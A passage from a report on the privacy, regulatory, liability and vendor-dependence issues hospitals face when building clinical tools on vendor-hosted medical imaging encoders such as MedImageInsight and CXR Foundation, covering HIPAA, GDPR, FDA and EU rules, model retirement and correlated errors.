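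In pathology, *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found that slide embeddings carry traces of the patient and the hospital, and that these traces were stronger in TITAN, an encoder designed for whole slides, than in an older model. But slides from one patient often share the same preparation, so this doesn't show that anyone could recognise the patient from a biopsy taken years later.

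Images can also be partly rebuilt from an encoder's output. Lee and Kim trained a network to do this with chest X-rays, and its reconstructions scored 0.722 for structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect copy. But they used 25,088 numbers per image, about 25 times as many as MedImageInsight returns. Chest X-rays also look much alike, so even a blurred average of them would probably score well above zero.

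Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings*, recovered descriptions of objects and scenes from embeddings of everyday photographs without rebuilding the pictures. The embeddings included those of commercial models from Google and Cohere. *TrustCLIP* (2026) argues that privacy tests based only on predicting attributes can miss what an image generator could reconstruct. It is unclear how well such methods would work on medical images. *Automatic Personal Identification Using a Single MRI Slice* makes the same point about reconstructing images from simpler kinds of features.

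A vendor that runs the encoder learns little more from the embeddings, because it has already received the image. Leaks from embeddings matter when a hospital publishes them, shares them with another team or stores them less carefully than the scans. Research groups that save embeddings to make a study reproducible should protect them as they would the images.

### How HIPAA treats images and embeddings

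HIPAA applies to identifiable health information held by hospitals and their business associates. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a hospital can take data outside the law's protection. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert documents that the risk of identification is very small. Under Safe Harbor, the more common method, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone.

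Safe Harbor's 18 kinds of identifiers include exact dates, device serial numbers and any other unique identifying number. A hospital using this method therefore has to replace the study and image numbers in a DICOM header before sending the file. The list also includes biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voiceprints, but it doesn't mention ribs or brain shape.

It is unsettled what counts as actual knowledge under Safe Harbor. A hospital's privacy officer who has read Packhäuser's study knows that chest X-rays can be matched, but not that a particular patient can be identified. Tonekaboni and colleagues think evidence that a model can link records to individuals could call Safe Harbor into question, though they say it is uncertain how the rule applies to leaks through models. The same difficulty arises with embeddings. A hospital should treat an embedding stored under a patient's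 record number as protected health information. If it removes the record number, getting an expert's assessment is safer than assuming that the embedding's 1,024 values can't identify anyone.

A business associate agreement lets a hospital lawfully share identifiable images with a vendor for an agreed purpose, so whether the data could identify patients is a less urgent question. It becomes more urgent if the hospital or vendor wants to pass the images or embeddings to anyone else.

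### How the GDPR treats them

Under the GDPR, health data get special protection, and only anonymous data fall outside the law. Replacing a name with a code usually isn't enough to make data anonymous. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, issued a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on who could realistically identify the patient.

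When a vendor processes data on a hospital's behalf, such as by computing embeddings, the EDPB uses the hospital's position to judge whether the data is personal. If the hospital can trace an X-ray to a patient, the X-ray is personal data for the vendor too, even if the vendor cannot identify the patient. For an independent research institute that receives coded records and decides how to use them, the EDPB uses the institute's own position. A vendor that used a hospital's images to train its own models would also be pursuing its own purpose, and would need its own legal basis if the images were personal data.

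Google's old terms banned personal data, which would have been awkward for European hospitals. If Google was acting on the hospital's behalf, an X-ray labelled with a code instead of the patient's name was still personal data as long as the hospital kept the key to the code.

The EDPB proposes three tests under which embeddings are anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to another record of the same person, or infer something specific about that person. Embeddings that fail any of the tests need further analysis. The brain-scan embeddings that Bajar and colleagues tested would probably fail the tests for linking and inference. They could still count as anonymous for a recipient if the real likelihood of identification was insignificant, for example because the recipient couldn't obtain other scans of the same people. A contract that forbids re-identification isn't enough,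 since the EDPB doesn't treat it as equivalent to a legal ban.

Hospitals also have to tell patients who receives their data. The EU's top court held in *EDPS v SRB* that this duty depends on whether the data were personal for the organisation that collected them, so a hospital can't leave a vendor out of its privacy notice just because the vendor sees only coded data.

Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area requires a further legal basis, such as an EU decision that the destination protects data adequately, or standard contract clauses. This includes embeddings if they are personal data. Even when the data is stored in a European data centre, access by support staff in the United States can count as a transfer. The vendor has its own duties under the transfer rules, including limits on handing data to foreign authorities.

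Much of this could still change. The EDPB guidance is a draft for consultation, and Tonekaboni and colleagues note that the EU AI Act sets no thresholds for how much a model may reveal about patients. For now, a European hospital should treat embeddings as personal data unless it has tested them and can show that they are not.

### What an endpoint adds to the cloud a hospital already uses

Many hospitals already keep patient records in commercial clouds. For a hospital that runs its image archive on Azure under a business associate agreement, MedImageInsight Premium probably adds little risk, because the same company already holds the images. Tonekaboni and colleagues also note that ordinary data breaches are often an easier way to get patient information than attacks on models.

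The provider of an ordinary endpoint has to decrypt an image to run the encoder on it, whereas a storage provider can hold files it can't read if the hospital encrypts them and keeps the keys. The endpoint may also create new copies and logs. If the vendor isn't the hospital's existing cloud provider, another company receives the images, and a breach there could expose patients from many hospitals.

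Fine-tuning adds a longer-lasting risk, because a trained model can retain information about the patients in its training data. Hellmich (2026) reports on a Technical University of Munich study that tested models trained on seven medical datasets. Most attempts to tell whether a patient's data had been used for training failed, but for some patients the answer was almost certain. If a model was trained only on patients from a cancer clinic, knowing that someone's data was used could be enough to reveal a diagnosis. If the hospital trains only a classifier head, and does so on its own computers, the vendor doesn't receive the labels, although the hospital should still be careful about sharing the head.

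When a hospital deploys the model on its own cloud endpoint, the model's developer is no longer a separate recipient of the patient data. The hospital chooses the region, decides how long to keep the logs and can delete the images itself. The cloud provider is still involved. If the hospital runs CXR Foundation on Google's cloud, Google is both the developer and the provider, but it acts as the host of the hospital's account. Kiraly and colleagues say this arrangement meets some users' rules on where data may go. Hospitals whose rules forbid any outside cloud have to download the weights.

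Running the model on a local server keeps images away from the cloud provider too, but their safety then depends on how well the hospital secures that server. A hospital that is months behind on security updates may protect patient data better with a well-configured cloud account.

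## Who is responsible for a clinical tool built on a vendor's model?

Whoever turns embeddings into a clinical finding is mostly responsible for it. Google and Microsoft say so in their terms, and regulators in the United States and Europe take a similar starting position. The law is much less clear about who is responsible when a vendor's change to the encoder makes the tool worse.

### What the vendors' terms allow

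Google launched CT Foundation for research only. Kiraly and Traverse wrote that nobody could use the model in patient care, and that neither it nor its embeddings could serve as a medical device. A hospital that used a CT Foundation head to flag brain bleeds for its radiologists would have broken the terms, even if it had tested the head carefully.

Microsoft lets customers build clinical products on its Premium models but accepts little of the risk. It says that neither model is a medical device and that nobody has established how well they work for diagnosis. Customers bear "sole responsibility" for any use, including checking the outputs and obtaining clearances. Microsoft is responsible for availability, security and "model governance", which it doesn't define. Under these terms, the hospital is responsible if the endpoint runs perfectly but returns embeddings that cause the hospital's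 classifier head to miss cancers.

Paying for the model makes little difference here. Microsoft's *MedImageInsight-onnx*, a faster version of the free model, comes with almost the same clause.

Microsoft's disclaimers seem at odds with the uses it suggests for its models. It lists fracture detection for MedImageInsight Premium and triage in busy reading rooms for CxrReportGen Premium. Aidoc needed FDA clearance to sell triage software. Microsoft can reasonably reply that it sells a component and the customer builds the device. But the disclaimers alone don't settle the matter, because the FDA can also consider how a company promotes a product when it decides what the product is for.

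Google's current licence for its open models forbids clinical use only if that use could lead a health regulator to treat Google as the device's manufacturer. The licence also excludes Google's liability as far as the law allows, even for direct damages, and requires users to compensate Google for claims over injuries caused by their use of the model. A small device maker whose product missed a cancer could therefore face both the patient's claim and Google's legal costs.

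Google's prohibited use policy bans "automated decisions" in areas that affect people's well-being, including healthcare, but lists this ban under misleading content. So it is unclear whether the ban covers a tool that moves urgent X-rays up a queue without deceiving anyone. A device maker should ask Google before relying on either reading.

### How a classifier head becomes a medical device

US law counts software as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. An embedding doesn't diagnose anything, and neither does a head that a research group uses to sort old scans. The same head becomes a device when a company offers it to flag collapsed lungs in patients. The law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions, but not software that analyses medical images.

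Most imaging AI reaches the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA's guidance on planned changes defines test data as data never used to train the model, generally from sites that didn't supply the training data. A company that builds on CXR Foundation therefore shouldn't test its product on the Boston X-rays used to train that model.

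The simplest way to keep all of a vendor's training images, including private ones, out of the test set is to use X-rays taken after the vendor finished the encoder. Google gives 2 August 2024 as the date it created version 2.0 of CXR Foundation, so X-rays taken after that can't have been in the training set. A continuously retrained encoder has no such date, so the tool's maker has to rely on the vendor's word about which images the vendor used.

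The maker also has to control software it didn't write. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers. Under it, the maker checks its suppliers and, where applicable, gets their written agreement to tell it about relevant changes before making them. IEC 62304, a standard for medical software, uses the term SOUP ("software of unknown provenance") for components like the vendor's model. Under that standard, the maker records the component's exact version, specifies what the component must do and reviews its known faults.

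For an encoder, this comes down to four things:

| What the maker needs to know | Why | CXR Foundation, downloaded | MedImageInsight Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version, including preprocessing | To sell the same thing it tested | Version 2.0.0, which the maker can store | Microsoft refreshes the weights and publishes no schedule |
| Sources of the training images | To keep test patients separate and look for missing groups | Sources and counts, but no breakdown by sex or age | "Enterprise-grade data" |
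| Known limits | To write the instructions and assess risks | May not work well outside India and the US | Diagnostic performance not established |
| Coming changes | To test them before they reach patients | The maker decides when to change | The maker needs a promise in its contract |

After the device goes on sale, the maker has to investigate complaints. If it learns that the device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it generally has 30 days to tell the FDA.

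### Approving changes in advance

A maker generally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and a new encoder usually could. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets the maker get approval for certain changes in advance. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop and test them, and assess their effects.

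Suppose a company sells a head that flags possible lung cancers. In its plan, the company could commit to refitting the head whenever the vendor releases a new encoder and testing it on stored X-rays from 139 patients with cancer. It would switch to the new encoder only if the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was above 80%. The new version would pass if it detected 125 of the cancers (90%), which gives a lower limit of 85%. If it detected 118 (85%), the lower limit would be 79%, and the company would keep the old encoder.

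This works only if the vendor lets the company test the new encoder first and keeps the old one running. The plan must also describe specific changes, which is hard if the vendor hasn't explained its retraining. The FDA might accept a plan for numbered releases with a test before each one, but would be unlikely to accept unannounced changes.

Changes the vendor doesn't announce are the most dangerous for the company. In the 2024 version of the guidance, the FDA warned that departing from an authorised plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", which makes it illegal to sell. The agency was writing about changes that manufacturers make themselves, and didn't say how it would treat a company whose vendor changed the encoder without telling it.

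A plan accepted in the United States may not be accepted elsewhere. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from an international forum of device regulators, notes that some jurisdictions may not allow such plans. The document also limits them to changes within the original intended use, so a company couldn't use one to add a new disease.

### What the FDA may ask of outside models

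The FDA's broader draft guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), doesn't directly address third-party or open-source foundation models, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list of planned guidance.

The FDA took up this question in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which requests comments and doesn't set policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is clear that the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, and that evaluating the foundation model is not enough. The FDA also asked how manufacturers could detect and respond to a vendor's updates, for example through contracts or technical controls.

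Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the rules the FDA is considering for such updates, which range from keeping records in the manufacturer's quality system to getting FDA authorisation before each change. Manufacturers could probably comply with a record-keeping rule if the vendor gave them notice of updates, but prior authorisation would be very hard to combine with a continuously retrained encoder.

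The paper also proposes voluntary "master files", in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information that device makers could refer to without seeing it. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a gel capsule maker telling the regulator its ingredients without telling the drug companies that buy the capsules. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists what the FDA would want in a file, including the sources of training data, results by subgroup, known failures in healthcare and commitments to announce updates.

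A master file would help most with the private training data that makers can't inspect. Having one wouldn't mean the model was approved for any use, and makers would still have to prove their own devices safe and effective, as Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports. The FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". They may not need to wait for a new scheme, though. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, says FDA staff suggested in 2024 that it use the existing master file programme for a model inside another company's device.

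The discussion paper covers generative AI, which includes report-writing models such as CxrReportGen Premium. A logistic regression on embeddings doesn't generate anything, so it is unclear whether any resulting rules would apply to it. Final rules may be years away. The FDA received more than 500 comments, and RAPS's *GenAI* describes them as offering competing advice.

### Cleared devices that contain a foundation model

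The FDA has cleared Aidoc's CT triage product, which is built on a foundation model. But Aidoc developed that model itself, so it can decide when the encoder changes and test each version first. The clearance is therefore weak evidence of how the FDA would treat a company that rents an encoder from Microsoft.

The FDA publishes a summary for cleared devices like Aidoc's. Its rules require the summary to cover the intended use, a comparison with an earlier device and the tests that support the claim of equivalence. They don't require a list of training images or the name of a component's supplier. A hospital that wants to know whether a cleared product depends on another company's endpoint should ask the manufacturer.

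UpDoc got clearance in December 2025 for a non-imaging device that uses a large language model under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a deterministic protocol, so fixed rules limit the harm that an odd answer from the language model can do. A classifier head lacks this protection because its only information about the patient comes from the embedding.

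### The European rules

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the intended purpose also decides whether software is a device, and regulators determine that purpose from the maker's advertising as well as its instructions. Software that informs diagnosis is at least class IIa, and moves into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that EU governments designate to assess devices. The maker generally also needs that body's approval for substantial changes.

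A device that uses AI and needs a notified body's assessment is also high-risk under the EU AI Act. The company that sells it will have to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties for medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Article 25 of the AI Act could help device makers a good deal, because it requires a company that supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the system's maker needs to comply. A European device maker could use this requirement to ask Microsoft for details of its retraining. US law gives device makers no comparable right.

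The article has large gaps, however, because it protects the supplier's trade secrets and exempts most free and open-source components. The open MedImageInsight probably qualifies for that exemption because it has an MIT licence. Google's models may not, since Google restricts how people use them.

Article 25 also makes a company or hospital responsible as the provider if it turns someone else's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider has to cooperate unless it has clearly ruled out that kind of use. Microsoft says its models aren't for diagnosis as supplied, but it also tells customers to obtain any clearances they need, which implies that it expects some of them to build medical products. It is hard to say whether Microsoft has clearly ruled out high-risk use.

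Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them for the companies that build on them. These duties began in August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 for models already on the market. An imaging encoder probably falls outside them, because the European Commission's guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ computing operations and can generate text, speech, images or video.

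MedImageInsight does neither. Microsoft trained it for 7,680 GPU-hours on V100s, which have a peak speed of about 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

7,680 × 3,600 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, not counting the training of the vision model that Microsoft started from. MedImageInsight also returns only embeddings and related scores. MedGemma is a more likely candidate because it writes text and handles many kinds of tasks.

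### Tools that a hospital builds for itself

Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation allows European hospitals to make devices for their own patients without involving a notified body. They still have to meet the general safety requirements, run a quality system, review how the tool performs and publish a declaration about it. They can't transfer the tool to another legal entity, so a university hospital that trained a classification head on top of a vendor's model couldn't share that head with an independent hospital.

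The hospital also has to show that no equivalent device on the market meets its patients' needs at the right level of performance. This will be difficult for a tool that detects collapsed lungs, since companies already sell such software, but easier for one that detects a rare childhood disease. It is unclear whether a tool counts as made and used inside the hospital if its encoder runs in Microsoft's data centre. This question doesn't arise if the hospital downloads the model and runs it on site. Because no notified body is involved, an in-house tool appears to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for devices.

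The US position is vaguer. The FDA has not generally treated doctors who write software solely for their own practice as device manufacturers, but a health system that runs a tool on a million patients is a very different case. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, rather than regulate it as a commercial device or leave it unregulated.

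### A missed cancer after an encoder update

Suppose a company sells a cleared tool that flags possible lung cancers on chest X-rays, using a vendor-hosted encoder. The tool's sensitivity was 90% when the company tested it. In March the vendor retrains the encoder without notice. The classifier that the company trained on the old encoder's output no longer fits the new output, and sensitivity falls to 75%. In April the tool doesn't flag a patient's tumour, the radiologist also misses it, and the patient is diagnosed ten months later.

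The vendor may have met all its obligations. If its contract covers only availability and security, it had no contractual duty to announce the change.

The device maker is in the weakest position. It should have asked the vendor for written assurance that it would be told of model changes, and it should have had some way to detect them itself. A daily check with a fixed set of X-rays would have revealed the new encoder within a day, and it costs so little that the company would struggle to justify skipping it. Once the company learned of the injury, it would have had to investigate and report it. In the EU, the deadline for reporting a serious incident is usually 15 days, or 10 if the patient died or suffered an unexpected serious deterioration.

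The hospital had to use the tool as instructed and have a radiologist read every X-ray, flagged or not. In the United States it would also have to report a serious injury to the manufacturer within ten working days. The hospital could hardly have noticed the problem from its own patients. A hospital with 200 such cancers a year sees about 17 a month, and a sensitivity of 75% measured on 17 cases has a margin of error of 21 percentage points.

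The patient has to show that the update made a difference. If sensitivity was s₁ before the update and s₂ after it, the chance that the old version would have caught a cancer that the new one missed is at least

(s₁ − s₂) / (1 − s₂)

If a new encoder lowers the tool's sensitivity from 90% to 75%, the chance that the old one would have caught a case the new one missed is at least 0.15/0.25, or 60%. That is enough for a court that asks whether something is more likely than not. If sensitivity had fallen only to 82%, the minimum would be 44% and the patient would need more evidence. The best evidence would come from running the patient's X-ray through the old encoder, but only the vendor can do that, and only if it kept the weights. The patient also has to show that the radiologist would have acted on an alert and that earlier treatment would have helped.

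US law is unclear about the vendor's share of the blame. States differ on whether software counts as a product under the strict liability rules for defective goods. A component supplier is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier played a substantial part in building it into the finished product. The vendor would argue that its new encoder was better on every benchmark, while the patient's lawyer would argue that the defect was changing it without warning when medical devices depended on it. Both arguments are reasonable, and courts have yet to settle the question. The manufacturer's 510(k) clearance from the FDA generally doesn't block injury claims under state law.

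Patients in the EU will find it somewhat easier to claim compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the device. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. Companies can't use a contract to escape liability to the patient, so a "sole responsibility" clause would affect only how the vendor and the device maker divide the compensation between them. It remains unclear whether an encoder is defective if it works well in general but no longer suits the head one customer built on it.

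If the hospital had trained the head itself, it would have no device maker to share the blame and few others to pass a legal claim on to. It would have had to get notice from the vendor, run the daily check and retest the tool, as well as treat the patient. De Almeida and colleagues warn that declining performance can expose both institutions and clinicians to legal liability.

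## What dependence on a vendor costs

A hospital that builds a tool on a vendor's endpoint needs that endpoint for as long as it uses the tool. The vendor may retire the model, change its prices or terms, or come under new ownership, and an outage may cut the hospital off from the model. If many hospitals rely on the same encoder, one fault can affect all their patients.

### How Microsoft retires a model

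Microsoft's Foundry platform has five stages for a model. Microsoft set out these rules in May 2026:

| Stage | Can customers start new deployments? | Do existing deployments work? |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Yes | Yes, but the weights may change |
| Generally available | Yes | Yes, with fixed weights |
| Legacy | Yes | Yes, but customers should plan a move |
| Deprecated | Only existing customers | Yes |
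| Retired | No | No, every request returns an error |

Microsoft normally deprecates a generally available model 12 months after launch and retires it at 18 months. It sets the retirement date at launch, sends a reminder at least 60 days beforehand and grants no extensions. It can skip the legacy stage, and it can retire a model early over a security or compliance problem.

Preview customers get less protection. Microsoft gives them at least 30 days' notice before either moving them to another version or switching the model off. If these rules apply to MedImageInsight Premium's private preview, a hospital should be able to replace, within a month, anything it builds on the model.

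In June 2026 neither MedImageInsight nor CxrReportGen was on Microsoft's retirement schedule. A hospital can infer little from their absence, because the schedule gives no date for many of the models it does include, such as Microsoft's own Phi-4. Microsoft says embedding models get longer timelines, but the only ones it names are OpenAI's text models, which it plans to retire on 15 April 2027. If Premium becomes generally available under the standard rules, Microsoft will have to keep the weights of each version unchanged. That would solve much of the reproducibility problem, but each version would be retired after 18 months.

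Eighteen months is short for a medical device. A company that spent a year training, testing and getting regulatory clearance for its tool would have six months to sell it before the encoder became unavailable. It might also struggle to add customers in that time. Microsoft defines an existing customer by Azure subscription, so a hospital that wanted to run the tool in its own new subscription couldn't deploy the encoder once it was deprecated.

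Microsoft also usually names a replacement only 90 to 120 days before the old model retires, and lets customers test it from about 90 days before. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting the time it spends waiting for the company's answers. A device maker that waited for Microsoft's replacement and then needed a new clearance would almost certainly have to switch its tool off for a while. An authorised change control plan could prevent this.

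A hospital that deploys the open MedImageInsight from Microsoft's catalogue still depends partly on Microsoft. When Microsoft retires a model that customers run on dedicated Azure machines, it also switches off their existing deployments. It retired its financial-report model 137 days after labelling it legacy. MedImageInsight wasn't on Microsoft's retirement list in May 2026. If Microsoft adds it, a hospital with its own copy of the weights can move the model to an ordinary rented server.

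The rules have also changed quickly. In November 2025, Microsoft promised users of most catalogue models at least 30 days in the legacy stage and 90 in the deprecated stage. By April 2026, it was warning that some providers might give less notice, and four models from xAI went from legacy to retired in 36 days. Microsoft typically gives at least 12 months' notice for other Azure features.

### Google's record

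Google closed CT Foundation's endpoint less than 14 months after launching it. Kiraly and Traverse had offered it to researchers for free, so those researchers probably had little claim to a long notice period.

Google has also retired several text-embedding models, and its customers have had trouble finding out when. In May 2025, Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* listed a retirement date of 18 November 2025 for text-embedding-004, which was barely a year old. By August, Google Cloud listed no retirement date for the model, and in May 2026 Google gave the date as 1 April 2027.

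Developers who used the same model through the Gemini API, a separate Google service, had less time. Choi (2025), in *Gemini Embedding now generally available in the Gemini API*, announced that it would end there on 14 January 2026. A customer who had also received an email about upgrading by the end of October asked on Google's forum which date was right (*What is the retirement date for text-embedding-004 model?*). That email may have concerned older models, since a similar one that intrafusion quotes in *Older Embedding models will be discontinued on Oct 30, 2025* doesn't mention text-embedding-004. The quoted email does list embedding-001, which Choi had said would end 11 weeks before 30 October.

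In *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026), a developer reported in February 2026 that both models had worked until a few days before and now returned only errors. Google replied that the old models had been free, used an old architecture and couldn't scale. Another user complained about having to "constantly recompute all embeddings". In *text-multilingual-embedding-002*, on another Google forum, a reply had advised geco1235 to recompute the embeddings for an entire database. By July 2026 Google's *Embeddings* listed a successor to the recommended replacement, although the replacement was still available for text.

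Text models sell in a larger and faster-moving market than X-ray encoders, so a hospital can't use these dates to predict when its own model will be retired. A closer parallel is multimodalembedding@001, a general-purpose Google model that accepts images. Google released it in February 2024 and plans to retire it in April 2027, a little over three years later. Google Cloud has also given longer notice for a medical service, deprecating its Healthcare Annotations API in May 2023 and shutting it down two years later.

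### What a hospital has to redo

When a vendor retires an encoder, the hospital has to refit every head, reset each threshold and retest each tool. If it uses the embeddings for search, it also has to embed its archive again. A device maker may also have to go back to the regulator.

Suppose a hospital has 500,000 archived X-rays and five heads. It kept the 2,780 labelled test images for each head, and it wants a radiologist to label 500 recent X-rays for each head in case its patients or scanners have changed. An engineer costs $75 an hour. A radiologist costs $200 an hour and labels 60 X-rays per hour.

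| Task | Assumed work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Embed the archive again | 500,000 images at Premium's list price | $337 |
| Refit five heads and reset the thresholds | 8 hours of engineering each | $3,000 |
| Retest on the stored images | 4 hours of engineering each, plus $9 in image fees | $1,509 |
| Label recent X-rays | 2,500 images | $8,333 |
| Total | | $13,179 |

Image fees make up less than 3% of the total. The hours are guesses, but even if staff costs were a quarter of these figures, the fees would be only about a tenth of the total. Microsoft likewise calls annotation "often the largest line item" in medical AI projects.

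A hospital that hadn't kept its test labels would have to relabel 13,900 images, for about $46,000. That would fall to about $9,300 if it could use the same X-rays for all five findings. A device maker would pay more than $20,000 for the FDA's standard 510(k) fee alone, and it could easily lose more in sales while its tool is off the market.

Pathology is the exception because each slide is divided into thousands of patches. An archive of 10,000 slides with 20,000 patches each contains 200 million images, and embedding them at Premium's list price would cost about $135,000. The GDELT Project warned about repeated embedding costs for far larger archives, but a pathology department could face a smaller version of the same problem. Running an open encoder would cost far less, about $650 at the speed Google measured for Path Foundation on a rented machine.

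### When the service fails

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The American Hospital Association said that day that some hospitals had noticed little effect, while others had delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients (*CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals*, 2024).

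Researchers at the University of California San Diego later measured the damage by scanning hospitals' internet-connected services before, during and after the crash. Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) lost at least one service, according to *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals* in Becker's Hospital Review. The team counted 1,098 separate outages, of which 239 affected direct patient care, including health records and imaging platforms. The median downtime was about five hours, according to This Week Health's *UCSD Study*. External scans can't detect a crashed workstation in a reading room, so the true damage was probably greater.

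This case doesn't favour local servers over the cloud, because the update crashed Windows machines in both. A hospital that ran its encoder on a Windows server with CrowdStrike's software would have lost access to the encoder too. Hosting the model locally protects against the vendor's failures, but the hospital still depends on the same operating systems and security software as many other organisations.

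Hospitals could tolerate a five-hour outage of most imaging tools. At a hospital that takes 500,000 X-rays a year, the tool would not check about 285 of them. If 2% of those showed a collapsed lung, about six patients would wait in the ordinary queue instead of moving to the front, though a radiologist would still read every image.

The main danger when a vendor's API fails is that nobody notices. If a tool shows an alert for a collapsed lung and nothing otherwise, clinicians can't tell a failed request from a normal X-ray. The software should mark each image it couldn't analyse and warn staff when failures accumulate.

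Short failures also add up, because a request passes through several systems. Suppose the hospital's network, its cloud account and the vendor's endpoint each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently. All three then work together 99.7% of the time:

0.999³ ≈ 0.997

That leaves about 26 hours a year without the tool. A service-level agreement won't make up for this, since cloud vendors usually compensate customers with a credit against the bill. For a hospital that spends $337 a year on embeddings, a full month's refund would be $28.

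### Prices, terms and owners

In January 2023 the drug company Bayer bought Blackford Analysis, whose platform let hospitals run imaging AI from many developers. The two companies had signed a development and licence agreement in 2020, which led to Bayer's own platform, Calantic, according to Imaging Technology News' *Bayer announced the acquisition of Blackford Analysis Ltd* (2023). In September 2025 Bayer announced that it was discontinuing Calantic and Blackford's products and services, as AuntMinnie's *Bayer AG* reports.

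In AuntMinnieEurope's *Major shake-up looms for AI platform sector*, an analyst who follows about 30 AI platforms said nearly 10% of spending on them "disappeared overnight". He blamed slow adoption, narrow reimbursement and the difficulty of connecting the software to hospital IT. These platforms delivered other companies' tools, so a hospital could lose access to a tool even if the tool's maker was doing well. A hospital that buys HOPPR's models through CARPL.ai likewise depends on both companies.

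Price rises are easier to survive than withdrawals, at least from today's low prices. But the work of switching gives a vendor room to charge more. If switching costs S, the hospital processes N images a year and it expects to use the new model for T years, then switching pays only if the saving per image is greater than

S / (N × T)

With S at $13,179, N at 500,000 and T at three years, switching saves money only if it cuts the price by more than $8.79 per 1,000 images. If a competitor charged what Premium costs now, Microsoft could raise its price to about $9.46 per 1,000, 14 times the current one, before the hospital would save money by leaving. Even then, the yearly bill would be only $4,730. For a device maker that needs a new clearance, S is much larger, so the vendor can raise prices further.

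Google never charged for the text embedding models it retired, but their replacement launched with a paid tier at $0.15 per million tokens (short pieces of text) and a free allowance for experiments. The price is low, but a research group that budgeted nothing would have to find the money.

Downloaded models can carry unfavourable terms too. Under the terms on PhysioNet, Google could suspend access to REMEDIS, its earlier research encoders, if it reasonably suspected that someone's use might harm a patient. This safety rule is sensible, but it leaves the decision to Google. Hospitals with a copy of the open MedImageInsight don't face this risk under its MIT licence.

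### When many hospitals share an encoder

Suppose two tools each miss 10% of cancers. If their errors are independent, both miss the same patient 1% of the time. If they always fail on the same patients, both miss 10%. In between, the chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p(1 − p)

where p is each tool's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation ρ | Cancers that both tools miss |
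|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.25 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

A second opinion from another hospital helps a patient much less if both hospitals use the same encoder. Similarly, a tool helps a radiologist much less if both overlook the same faint nodules.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) measures this effect in several fields, including dermatology. It compares how often every decision-maker fails the same person with how often that would happen if their errors were independent. Shared failures were more frequent than independence predicts, both among well-known skin-image models and among board-certified dermatologists. The dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models', so AI did not introduce correlated error to medicine.

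Two tools' errors can be correlated just because some images are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated tools each miss 5% of the easy cancers and 30% of the hard ones, and a fifth of cancers are hard. Each tool misses 10% overall, but they both miss the same 2%, twice what independence predicts. The dermatology result doesn't separate this effect from any that a shared encoder adds. A better test would train many heads on one encoder and many on several different encoders, using the same patients, and compare how often the heads in each group fail together.

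Encoders that condense an image into one embedding tend to lose small lesions, so every head on such an encoder shares that blind spot. Heads on different encoders can also share a blind spot if they learn from the same misleading data. In the Emory study, no frozen encoder helped a head find small collapsed lungs in patients without a chest tube for this reason.

Tools within one hospital can also share a model. Microsoft's jamesonmerkow recommends a single foundation model with many small adapters instead of up to 100 separate models. This would make maintenance much easier, but one bad encoder update could break every tool at once.

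In the earlier example, an update lowers sensitivity for lung cancer from 90% to 75%. If 100 hospitals use that encoder and each sees 200 such cancers a year, their tools miss an extra 250 a month. If each hospital had its own encoder, one bad update would add only two or three missed cancers a month. But failures would be more frequent with 100 encoders that could go wrong, so the long-run average number of missed cancers might be the same.

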